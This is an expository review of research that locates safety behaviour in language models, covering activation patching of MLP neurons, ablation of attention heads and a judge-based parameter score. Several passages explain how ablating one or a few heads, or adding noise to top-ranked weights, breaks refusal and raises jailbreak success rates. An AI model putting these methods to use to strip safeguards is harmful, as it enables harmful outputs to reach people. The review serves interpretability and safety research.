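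3. The fine-tuned model's most likely next token, perhaps "I", goes onto the end of the text.
4. Both models then read the request followed by "I", and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The two models differ only in the multipliers on their MLP neurons, so copying all of those neurons' activations would make the fine-tuned model behave exactly like the DPO model. The experiment therefore tests how few neurons need to be copied.

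### How much safety came back

Chen and colleagues measured safety with a cost model, a language model that other researchers had trained to score how harmful each answer is. Lower scores are safer, and scores above zero count as harmful. The team took 200 test prompts from each of BeaverTails, RedTeam, HarmBench and JailbreakLLMs, four red-teaming datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

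Copying activations from more neurons, starting from the top of the ranking, made the answers steadily safer. At about 20,000 neurons, the fine-tuned models reached over 90 percent of the DPO models' safety score on BeaverTails. This percentage overstates the recovery because the fine-tuned models didn't start from zero. Gemma scored −8.2 before patching, −12.6 with the copied activations and −13.6 after DPO, where lower is safer. The patched model had 93 percent of the DPO model's score, but the unpatched model already had 60 percent of it. Copying the activations produced 4.4 points of DPO's 5.4-point improvement, or 81 percent.

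The table shows the percentage of DPO's improvement that copying recovered, calculated from the paper's average scores. The last column shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles before and after patching.

| Model | Neurons copied | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% | 5.4 → 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% | 5.2 → 5.3 |
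| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% | 7.5 → 7.6 |

The effect carried over to all four datasets, although the neurons had been identified using a fifth. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles hardly changed, which matters because a cost model might well rate gibberish as harmless. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the patched models also began to refuse harmless requests, as the hybrid with copied MLP weights did in Zong and colleagues' experiment.

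Patching also worked on the base models, which had no chat training. On BeaverTails it closed about two-thirds of the gap between each base model and its DPO version. Chen and colleagues conclude that the safety neurons already exist after pretraining and that safety training uses them. Their training method partly guarantees this result, because (IA)³ can only rescale existing neurons.

A control experiment copied the activations of 20,000 random neurons from the DPO model, with the same number in each layer as in the safety set. This had no effect on safety, so copying just any large set of neurons isn't enough. But most random neurons had barely changed during DPO, and copying an activation that is nearly the same in both models can't have much effect. A harder test would use neurons that changed as much as the safety neurons, but for reasons unrelated to safety.

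### Stability

Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was also above 0.95. The random seed therefore has little influence on which neurons the method selects. But all five runs used the same base models and training data and could adjust only one multiplier per neuron, which limited how much their results could differ.

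Changing the prompts used to score neurons is closer to the test that Li and colleagues call convergent identifiability. When Chen and colleagues selected neurons with prompts from three safety datasets, copying each set of neurons had a similar effect. Neurons selected with reasoning or general helpfulness prompts worked less well. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of the sets but not how much the sets overlapped.

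### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues repeated DPO with seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons by change score each time. In Llama-2-7B, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar to each other and much less similar to the other rankings. About 15,000 neurons were in both the safety and helpfulness sets.

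They then copied the activations of these shared neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. A higher harm score means the answers are less safe. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, and higher is better.

| Model | Direction of copying | Change in harm score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
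| Llama-2-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, the model that received the activations became more like the model that supplied them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons.

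The overlap could arise simply because neurons with large activations tend to have large changes in activation, whatever the training is for. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rankings for reasoning would then have matched too. The copying results are also less surprising than they look. These neurons are among those that changed most in both models, so replacing their activations should make one model resemble the other.

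The results also do not show that a model must give up much helpfulness to be safe. When the Mistral model trained for helpfulness received activations from the one trained for safety, its harm score fell by 11.9 points and its helpfulness score by only 1.1. Each model was trained for only one of these goals, and training for both might produce activations that serve both reasonably well.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness data or both. They selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest average activation for each goal and found that nearly half were shared, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. Copying the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model pushed it one way when they came from a helpfulness model and the other way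 when they came from a harmlessness model. The mixed models often did worse than the specialized ones, so training for both goals hadn't resolved the conflict between them.

This supports the shared-neuron account in a different kind of model, though neurons active on nearly all text would also add to the overlap. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried a change score adapted from Chen and colleagues, and found that ablating the neurons with the highest average activation did more damage than ablating those with the highest change scores. That may be because ablation removes a neuron's whole activation, while copying alters only the part that training changed. If DPO raises an activation from 2.0 to 2.5, setting it to zero removes 2.5, but copying it into the earlier model adds only 0.5. The best score for choosing neurons may therefore depend on whether they will be ablated or copied.

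### What restoration adds to removal

Damage to the model is a much less plausible explanation for the effects of restoration than for those of removal, because random damage is unlikely to make a model's answers safer while leaving its perplexity almost unchanged. Removal can also understate a component's importance, since other components may take over some of its function, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes for attention heads.

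*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that restoring a behavior by copying activations tests whether those activations are sufficient for the behavior, not whether they are necessary. Copying the activations of a different set of neurons might have worked too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, partly because a model may have several redundant circuits for the same behavior. Chen and colleagues came closest to a removal test when they copied the helpful model's activations into the safe model, which made the safe model less safe.

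The experiment also doesn't show that the 20,000 selected neurons are sufficient to produce safe answers by themselves. The copied activations come from a complete DPO model, which has already processed the request with all its heads and neurons. In Llama and Mistral, most of the selected neurons are in later layers, where the residual stream may already represent the request as harmful. Copying their activations could transfer this classification even if other components produced it. The fine-tuned model also needs new activations from the DPO model for every token.

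The harm scores are hard to compare with the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues report, because a lower average score could mean fewer harmful answers or the same number of harmful answers with firmer refusals. Chen and colleagues compared the cost model's scores with GPT-4's safety ratings of the same answers and found a correlation of −0.77, which is negative because GPT-4 gave safer answers higher ratings. The two broadly agree but would still rank many individual answers differently.

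The method also needs a matching model from before safety training, and developers don't always release one. Even when they do, full fine-tuning may have changed what individual neurons respond to and output, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their results. Training with (IA)³ produced fairly safe models: their Llama-2-7B scored −11.8 on BeaverTails, against about −14.0 for Meta's chat version. But it confined every change to the MLP neurons, so the study can't show how much attention heads would contribute to safety in a model trained in the usual way.

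Other research suggests that DPO's effects can be spread across many neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models and found that DPO shifted activations across all the MLP neurons. The "toxic" neurons emphasized in earlier explanations accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Even if every neuron shifts a little, a few percent of them could still produce most of an effect, but ranking neurons by size of change would miss small shifts that matter only in combination.

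## Testing attention heads one at a time

Chen and colleagues left the role of attention heads open. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a less cautious chat model built on the same base model, Llama-2-7B. Ablating one of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads was enough to make it answer most harmful requests, but only with one of the two ablation methods they tried.

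### Scoring a head by the change in the next token

To score a head, Zhou and colleagues run the model on a harmful request with and without that head, and compare the probabilities of each possible next token. The Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

Ships = Σ p(token) × log[ p(token) / q(token) ]

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score is zero if the ablation changes nothing, and it is never negative. The score is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to write a full answer for every head. Zhou and colleagues say their method takes 6 hours on one GPU, compared with about 850 hours for methods that generate full answers.

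Suppose a model can begin its answer in only three ways, two of which start a refusal.

| Ablated head | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Ships | Drop in refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |

Heads A and B get the same score, although ablating A makes the model comply and ablating B only changes the wording of its refusal. Head C also scores above zero, even though ablating it makes the model refuse more often. Zhou and colleagues argue that this seldom matters in practice, because refusals of different harmful requests look much alike and most heads have little effect, so any departure from the usual refusal is probably a step toward answering.

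The last column uses a different formula, from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Ships as the average drop in the probability of refusing, with any rise counted as zero. That score would separate head A from the other two. The original Ships paper defines the score by KL divergence, although Zhou co-authored both papers.

### Flattening attention and shrinking output

Zhou and colleagues use two ablations, one that alters how a head divides its attention among the tokens and one that alters what the head writes to the residual stream.

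The first ablation, called undifferentiated attention, multiplies the head's query or key matrix by a number close to zero. The match scores between queries and keys all come out near zero, so if the head can attend to i tokens, each gets a share of about 1/i. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is now the plain average of the values. The second ablation, called scaling contribution, multiplies the value matrix by a number close to zero. This leaves the head's attention unchanged but shrinks its output to almost nothing, which has practically the same effect as the usual method of setting the output to zero.

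For example, a head might read a start marker with the value (0, 0), "tax" with the value (3, 0) and "fraud" with the value (0, 3). The table shows what the head writes in two situations.

| Attention to the three tokens | Normal output | Output after shrinking | Output after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (0.3, 2.4) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the first row, the head picks out "fraud". Shrinking removes this signal, and flattening replaces it with a blend that gives "fraud" no more weight than "tax". In the second row, the head attends only to the start marker and outputs nothing. Shrinking therefore has no effect, but flattening makes the head produce output.

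The second situation is common in real models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that are dormant on most tokens, meaning that they attend to the first token and add almost nothing to the stream. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains this as a learned way of doing nothing. A head's proportions must add up to one, so it can't simply attend to no tokens, but it can attend to one with a near-zero value. Flattening prevents this, so it can add a new signal as well as remove an old one.

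### One head for each request

Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. For each request, they ablated the head with the highest Ships score and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Flattening raised average ASR from 4 to 64 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna. Shrinking had a smaller effect on both models.

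Ablating one head alters a reported 0.006 percent of the model's parameters. But the head is chosen separately for each request, and the top head can differ between requests.

The 64 percent figure also comes from an unusual setting, in which the researchers left out the system prompt and replaced Llama 2's chat format with a bare template of "Query" and "Answer". They argue that a system prompt provides safety of its own, which would obscure what the weights contribute. As evidence, they found that two base models refused nearly all harmful requests when given suitable instructions. With Llama 2's official format and system prompt, as in ordinary use, the effect was smaller but still large, with ablation raising ASR from zero to a little over 30 percent.

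Zhou and colleagues counted successes by keyword, with some precautions that Wei and colleagues did not report. They read outputs of the altered models and added phrases to the list of refusal phrases. They also counted very short or repetitive answers as failed attacks. This should keep much of the gibberish out of the ASR, though rambling text with no listed phrase would still count as a success. Some successful attacks were also likely counted as refusals, because the list includes ordinary words such as "However".

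### From single requests to a dataset

To find heads that matter for many requests at once, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's internal activity instead of its output. They record the final layer's residual stream for every harmful request and stack the recordings in a matrix M, with one row per request. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors, M = U Σ Vᵀ. The first few columns of U describe the main patterns in how the requests resemble and differ from one another. The researchers ablate a head, compute U again, and add up the angles between the old and new patterns:

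dataset Ships = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φᵣ

These angles are called principal angles, and their cosines are the singular values of U(before)ᵀ U(after), where each U keeps only its first r columns. With two requests and one column, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between two vectors. If the column changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees.

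This score is a less direct measure of refusal than KL divergence. It would be zero if an ablation rotated every request's activation in the same way, even if every answer changed. It would also be high for a model that still refused every request, if the ablation rearranged the requests' activations relative to one another.

Heads may also work together, so the researchers built a search for groups, the Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara.

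1. Start with an empty group.
2. Add each remaining head to the group in turn, ablate the enlarged group and compute its dataset score.
3. Keep the head that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group has the chosen size.

Finding three heads one at a time takes about 3,000 tests, while testing every possible trio would take about 178 million. The faster search can miss heads that matter only in combination, since a head that has no effect by itself will not be chosen first.

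The next table shows how many percentage points ASR rose when Zhou and colleagues ablated groups chosen in this way.

| Model | Ablation | Test requests | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Flattening | MaliciousInstruct | +63 | +72 | +66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Flattening | JailbreakBench | +58 | +68 | +63 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Shrinking | MaliciousInstruct | +1 | +2 | +3 |
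| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Shrinking | JailbreakBench | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | Flattening | MaliciousInstruct | +13 | +9 | +9 |
| Vicuna-7B | Flattening | JailbreakBench | +24 | +41 | +36 |
| Vicuna-7B | Shrinking | MaliciousInstruct | +11 | +10 | +14 |
| Vicuna-7B | Shrinking | JailbreakBench | +16 | +4 | +5 |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, flattening one fixed head worked almost as well as choosing a new head for every request, so the single-head result doesn't depend on choosing the head per request. Flattening three heads worked slightly better than flattening one, but the attack success rate fell with larger groups. Zhou and colleagues found that removing too many heads makes the model write nonsense, which they count as a failed attack. The results for Vicuna are much weaker.

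The researchers also flattened all 1,024 heads one by one and measured ASR directly instead of using Ships. Flattening most heads barely changed ASR. The few heads that noticeably raised ASR when flattened were the same on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat one head in an early layer stood out.

### Why the two ablations disagree

Zhou and colleagues ranked Llama-2-7B-Chat's heads by dataset score under each ablation, and the two top-ten lists had almost no heads in common. The heads found by flattening were also more consistent across datasets. The researchers conclude that safety heads extract information about harm from the request. They argue that flattening prevents this, while shrinking does little because redundant parts of the model make up for the missing output.

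This explanation doesn't account for why flattening the head breaks refusal when shrinking it does not. Shrinking removes everything the head writes, including any information it has extracted about harm, so a refusal that depended on this information should fail too. Redundant parts of the model may prevent that failure, but they are still there when the head is flattened. The flattened head's output must therefore make a difference, perhaps by giving later layers misleading input or by keeping the redundant parts from compensating.

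A further test on Llama-2-7B-Chat supports the same conclusion. ASR on the three collections was 59 to 67 percent with "the safety head" flattened and 5 to 7 percent with it shrunk. If both ranges refer to the same head, as the wording suggests, the model refuses almost normally without that head's output.

The lists may differ because the two ablations are sensitive to different kinds of head. Shrinking can have a large direct effect only on heads that normally add a lot to the residual stream, while flattening can also have a large direct effect on heads that normally add almost nothing. Measuring how much the selected heads normally add would test this.

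Other researchers also found that no single head was essential for refusal when they zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, one at a time (*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, 2026). Some broader ablations of the model's attention layers seemed to stop refusals, but the outputs were gibberish.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, silenced heads in larger groups. They scored each head by how much it writes along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified, then masked the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads masked, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a detailed answer to a request it had refused. With about 200 masked, models produced very short or incoherent text. Silencing heads can evidently weaken refusal, but it seems to take dozens of them. Huang and colleagues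 then trained models to spread safety over more heads.

Which heads are selected also depends on the method. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the heads that Huang and colleagues found are mostly in the middle and upper layers, but the head that stood out under flattening is in an early layer. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selected heads in reasoning models by their attention to an empty thinking section, and found that the most influential ones were in the lower layers. A late head can directly write the refusal signal, while an early head may matter because many later components read its output.

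### Where safety training acted

Zhou and colleagues also built a hybrid model by replacing only the attention weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat with those of the base model. This removed every change that chat and safety training had made to the attention heads, yet the hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model.

So the changes that training made to the attention weights aren't necessary for refusal. The necessary changes must be mostly in the other weights, most of which are in the MLP layers. The weight-copying experiments by Zong and colleagues, which test whether copied weights are enough to produce refusals, support the same conclusion. In a larger follow-up with 100 harmful prompts, copied MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copied attention weights produced 8.

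A head can matter to refusal even if safety training didn't change it. During pretraining, it might learn to carry information about a word like "fraud" to the end of the request, and safety training might then teach later MLP neurons to respond to that information by producing a refusal. Restoring the head's old weights wouldn't impair refusal, because the head already carried the information before safety training, but flattening its attention would disrupt that transfer. Ablating heads could therefore find a head that a search for weights changed by safety training would miss.

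Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining. They also found that the top-ten lists for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna overlap considerably, which would be expected if both models inherited their safety heads from Llama-2-7B. But the lists would also overlap if these heads strongly affected the models' output on all kinds of text. The base model's attention weights would work just as well in that case, so the hybrid doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

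### Counting altered parameters

Zhou and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones by the share of parameters altered in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They report an attack success rate of 73 percent for Wei and colleagues' ActSVD method and 64 percent for Chen and colleagues' neuron method, each of which altered about 5 percent of parameters. Their own method, flattening three attention heads, reached 72 percent and altered 0.018 percent of parameters. They describe this as an improvement in precision of three orders of magnitude, but the share altered is about 280 times smaller, not 1,000.

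Such counts are a poor measure of how localized a behavior is, partly because they depend on which unit is counted. Yu and colleagues learned an on-off switch for each component of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a judge model to count harmful answers. With attention heads as the components, removing 8.9 percent of them raised ASR to 60 percent. With neurons, which in this study include units inside the attention layers, removing 0.3 percent raised it to 96 percent. By this count, safety looks far more concentrated in neurons than in heads, whereas the comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests the reverse.

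The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much of the model it affects. Changing a few weights in an early head can alter most of what the model computes. Removing one super weight can destroy a model's ability to write, but that doesn't mean the ability is stored in that weight. Similarly, the 0.018 percent figure shows how small an edit can disrupt refusal, but not how many other components refusal normally uses.

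### Safety or any large change

Wei and colleagues used ordinary instructions to exclude weights that the model needs for everything, but both versions of the Ships score use only harmful requests. A head that strongly affects all text could therefore rank as a safety head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes KL divergence as comparing the model's full output, unlike measures that focus on a specific task.

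KL divergence also ignores the direction of a change, so Ships could rank heads that work against refusal as highly as heads that support it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models work against refusal. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) zeroed heads linked to a jailbreak that puts harmful requests in the past tense. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 42 to 29 percent, while zeroing random heads typically lowered it by one or two points.

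A score that accounts for direction would avoid this problem. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors control refusal, uses a directional KL divergence. This measure takes the altered model's distance from each of two reference outputs and subtracts one from the other to show which behavior the model has moved toward. A simpler measure, the difference between the raw scores of two competing tokens, gave much the same results.

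Flattening the head that stood out in Llama-2-7B-Chat gives better evidence of its role than its Ships score does. Flattening it raised ASR, while flattening most other heads did not, so the effect isn't a general consequence of flattening. Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating safety heads reduced accuracy only a little on five multiple-choice tests, and that flattening usually left accuracy higher than standard pruning methods did. Severe general damage is therefore unlikely, although multiple-choice tests can miss a decline in the model's writing.

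Comparing the head with typical heads is still a fairly easy test to pass, because flattening a typical head changes very little. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used a somewhat stricter control. Ablating heads that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a letter in multiple-choice questions raised the probability of refusal from under 1 percent to about 5 percent, while ablating equal numbers of random heads from the same layers left it almost unchanged. An even stricter test would use other heads whose flattening alters answers to harmless requests as much as flattening the supposed safety head does. If the model still refused harmful requests after those heads were flattened, there would be much stronger evidence that the supposed safety head has a special role in safety.

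## Scoring parameters with a safety judge

SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the probability of a refusal that the researchers chose in advance. But a model can respond safely in other words, and a base model may seldom refuse at all. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called the Expected Safety Impact (ESI). The model writes its own responses, a second model judges whether they are safe, and the ESI measures how much each weight affects that judgment.

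### From a judge's rating to a score

The judge is Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that gives the probability that a response is safe. For a model with weights θ, S(θ) is the average of this probability over harmful requests and the responses that the model writes to them. If each weight θᵢ changes by a small amount Δθᵢ, the same straight-line approximation that SNIP uses gives

change in S ≈ Σ (∂S/∂θᵢ) × Δθᵢ

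A weight's effect therefore depends on its gradient and on how far it moves. SNIP estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, so the move is as large as the weight itself. A score based on the gradient alone treats all weights as moving equally far. Qi, Wu and colleagues instead wanted the amount by which a weight might typically change, for example during fine-tuning, and they used a standard deviation σ to estimate it:

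ESI = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

If Δθᵢ is random with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its contribution to the change in S has a standard deviation of |σ × ∂S/∂θᵢ|. ESI therefore measures the typical size of a weight's effect on S, whether good or bad.

Qi, Wu and colleagues compute σ from one copy of the model, where each weight has only one value, so σ must describe the spread of a group of weights, presumably the matrix that the weight belongs to. They argue that this spread differs between layers and modules, and that earlier scores ignored the difference. They don't check whether weights in a matrix with a larger spread move further during fine-tuning.

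The three scores can disagree completely, as in this example with the same kind of gradient throughout.

| Weight | σ of its matrix | Gradient | Gradient alone | Gradient × weight | Gradient × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 6 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

ESI ranks the first weight highest, while SNIP's formula ranks it lowest because removing a weight that is already close to zero changes little. If σ is the same throughout a matrix, it only affects how that matrix's weights rank against weights in other matrices.

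### Passing gradients through sampled text

The gradient of S is hard to compute because the model's response consists of whole words. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every word the same, so the judge's rating doesn't change and the gradient isn't useful. Occasionally the change makes the model choose a different word and the rating jumps, which doesn't give a useful gradient either.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces each chosen word with a mixture that is almost entirely that word. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a score of 2 and "Sure" a score of 1. Adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the word with the higher total is equivalent to ordinary sampling. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, and "Sorry" is chosen. The relaxation divides the totals by a small number called the temperature and converts them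 into proportions. At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is 98.2 percent "Sorry" and 1.8 percent "Sure". If a change in some weight raises the score of "Sure" by 0.01, "Sorry" is still chosen, but its share falls to 98.0 percent.

The judge receives the mixture instead of the word, so its rating also shifts slightly. The chain rule then links the rating to the weight through the mixture. Since the two models may divide text into different tokens, Qi, Wu and colleagues match only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies.

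The judge's confidence also affects the result. Its probability P responds to small changes in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at P = 0.99. Other things being equal, borderline responses therefore influence ESI far more than firm refusals.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) simplified the judge's part of the calculation in a follow-up, *ASCENT*, and tested the predictions. They changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B in various directions and measured safety on new harmful requests. For changes of the size their method uses, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.92 with Llama Guard as the judge and 0.84 with GPT-4o. When they doubled the size, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.68. The gradient predicts the safety effects of small weight changes well, but it becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

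### Adding noise to the top-ranked weights

To compare ESI with earlier scores, Qi, Wu and colleagues ranked each model's weights using AdvBench requests and added random noise to the highest-ranked ones. They then tested the model on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, which disguises such requests. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack.

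The table gives the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after noise is added to 1 percent of the weights. The neuron score measures how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is switched off. The last three models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | Before | Random | Neuron score | Gradient alone | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
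| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.5 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 26.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
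| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 20.1 | 21.2 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |

ESI had the largest effect in every model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise in 0.1 percent of the weights raised ASR to 42.4 percent with ESI, while with SNIP it took noise in 5 percent of the weights to reach 47.8 percent. Results were similar on WildJailbreak, where noise in 1 percent of the same model's weights raised ASR from 30.5 to 67.5 percent with ESI and to 50.5 percent with SNIP.

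ESI differs from SNIP in both the gradient it uses and what it multiplies the gradient by, and Qi, Wu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. The choice of gradient probably matters more. SNIP and the gradient-only score both start from a loss, and their results differ by at most 7 points in every model. ESI, which starts from the judge's rating, beats SNIP by 13 to 23 points.

The result for the Qwen2.5-14B base model is surprising because this model had no explicit safety training for the noise to undo. Its pretraining text may have given it some tendency to refuse or evade harmful requests. The earlier scores identified almost nothing in this model.

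Qi, Wu and colleagues also recomputed ESI with a much smaller judge, GPTFuzz. The ASRs were within 3 points of the originals in all the models they compared. The method's effect therefore doesn't depend on the particular judge used, although two rankings can have similar effects without selecting the same weights.

### Why SNIP looks weaker than in Llama 2

When Wei and colleagues removed under 3 percent of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, chosen by SNIP score, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 92 percent. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to the top 3 percent of weights by SNIP score raised ASR only to 44 percent. At least four differences between the experiments could contribute to this gap.

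The difference between the models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and Kim raised ASR in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 80 percent or more by removing a small share of its units, although they used a different score.

How the weights are changed also matters. SNIP predicts the effect of setting a weight to zero, and it favors large weights. Setting a weight of 0.06 to zero removes all of it, while noise with a typical size of 0.01 barely alters it. ESI estimates the effect of a random change, so a test with random noise suits it better.

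Wei and colleagues used keyword matching, which counts gibberish as a successful attack, while GPT-4o's strict grading counts it as a failed one. Damage to the model's writing would therefore have raised ASR in the first study and lowered it in the second.

Qi, Wu and colleagues took the top SNIP weights without set difference, the step Wei and colleagues had used to avoid removing weights that the model needs for everything. ESI didn't use set difference either, so the comparison was even in that respect, but it didn't test SNIP in the form that had worked best. Li and colleagues later ran both SNIP and Wanda with and without set difference.

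The experiment therefore doesn't show that SNIP is bad at finding weights whose removal stops refusals. To find out, researchers would have to select weights with each score, using set difference for both, then zero each set and grade the responses in the same way.

### Utility and the direction of the effect

Qi, Wu and colleagues did not measure utility after adding the noise. They tested math, general knowledge and coding only on models they had fine-tuned, which is a separate use of ESI. The strict grading provides indirect evidence that some utility remained, because a model that fully carries out 59 percent of harmful requests can still write coherent text. But the noise could have damaged other abilities, so whether the located weights affect only safety remains untested.

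The random control is also weak. It matches the number of weights but not the layers they come from, so ESI might have found sensitive layers rather than particular weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control in an experiment that added refusals instead of removing them. Zeroing selected rows of weights made the models refuse requests involving hate and crime, while zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not.

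Eswar and colleagues also found that a consistent ranking can be wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Wanda that scores whole rows produced almost the same ranking with 8 text samples as with 128. But zeroing the 30 percent of rows it ranked least important raised perplexity to about 360,000, compared with 98 when a gradient-based method chose the rows.

The noise raised ASR in all eight models, which is puzzling because random noise of this kind normally averages zero. By ESI's own approximation, it should make a model safer about as often as it makes it less safe. A model that already refuses most requests has little room to improve, but this doesn't explain the rise from 55 to 79 percent in the Qwen base model. The noise was probably too large for the straight-line approximation to hold, though Qi, Wu and colleagues don't report its size. Weights with large gradients may simply be ones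 that can't change much in either direction without making the model less safe.

ESI, like SNIP, ignores the sign of a weight's effect, so it can give high scores to weights that work against safety. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons. In a model with two billion parameters, the ten neurons that gradient methods ranked highest worked against safety, and ablating them made the model lean further toward safety. Gradient methods did better than the study's own signed score on Llama models but worse on Qwen models.

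### Value matrices and experts

Qi, Wu and colleagues added up the ESI scores in each part of a model to see where safety-critical weights are concentrated. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the totals were highest in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention heads. The MLPs in those layers also contained many high-scoring weights.

This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7B-Chat stays nearly as safe when its attention weights are replaced with those of its base model. They tested whether safety requires the changes that training made to attention, while ESI estimates where a new change would affect safety most. A value matrix determines what a head can write to the residual stream, so noise in that matrix sends misleading signals to every later layer.

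The design of newer models may contribute too. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each set of values, so changing one value weight alters the output of all four.

In mixture-of-experts models, the highest totals were in the MLPs of the late layers. Each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion weights at a time. Experts hold most of the weights, so they would have high totals even if their individual weights did not score unusually high. The shift from middle to late layers is harder to explain by the number of weights, because each layer has about the same number.

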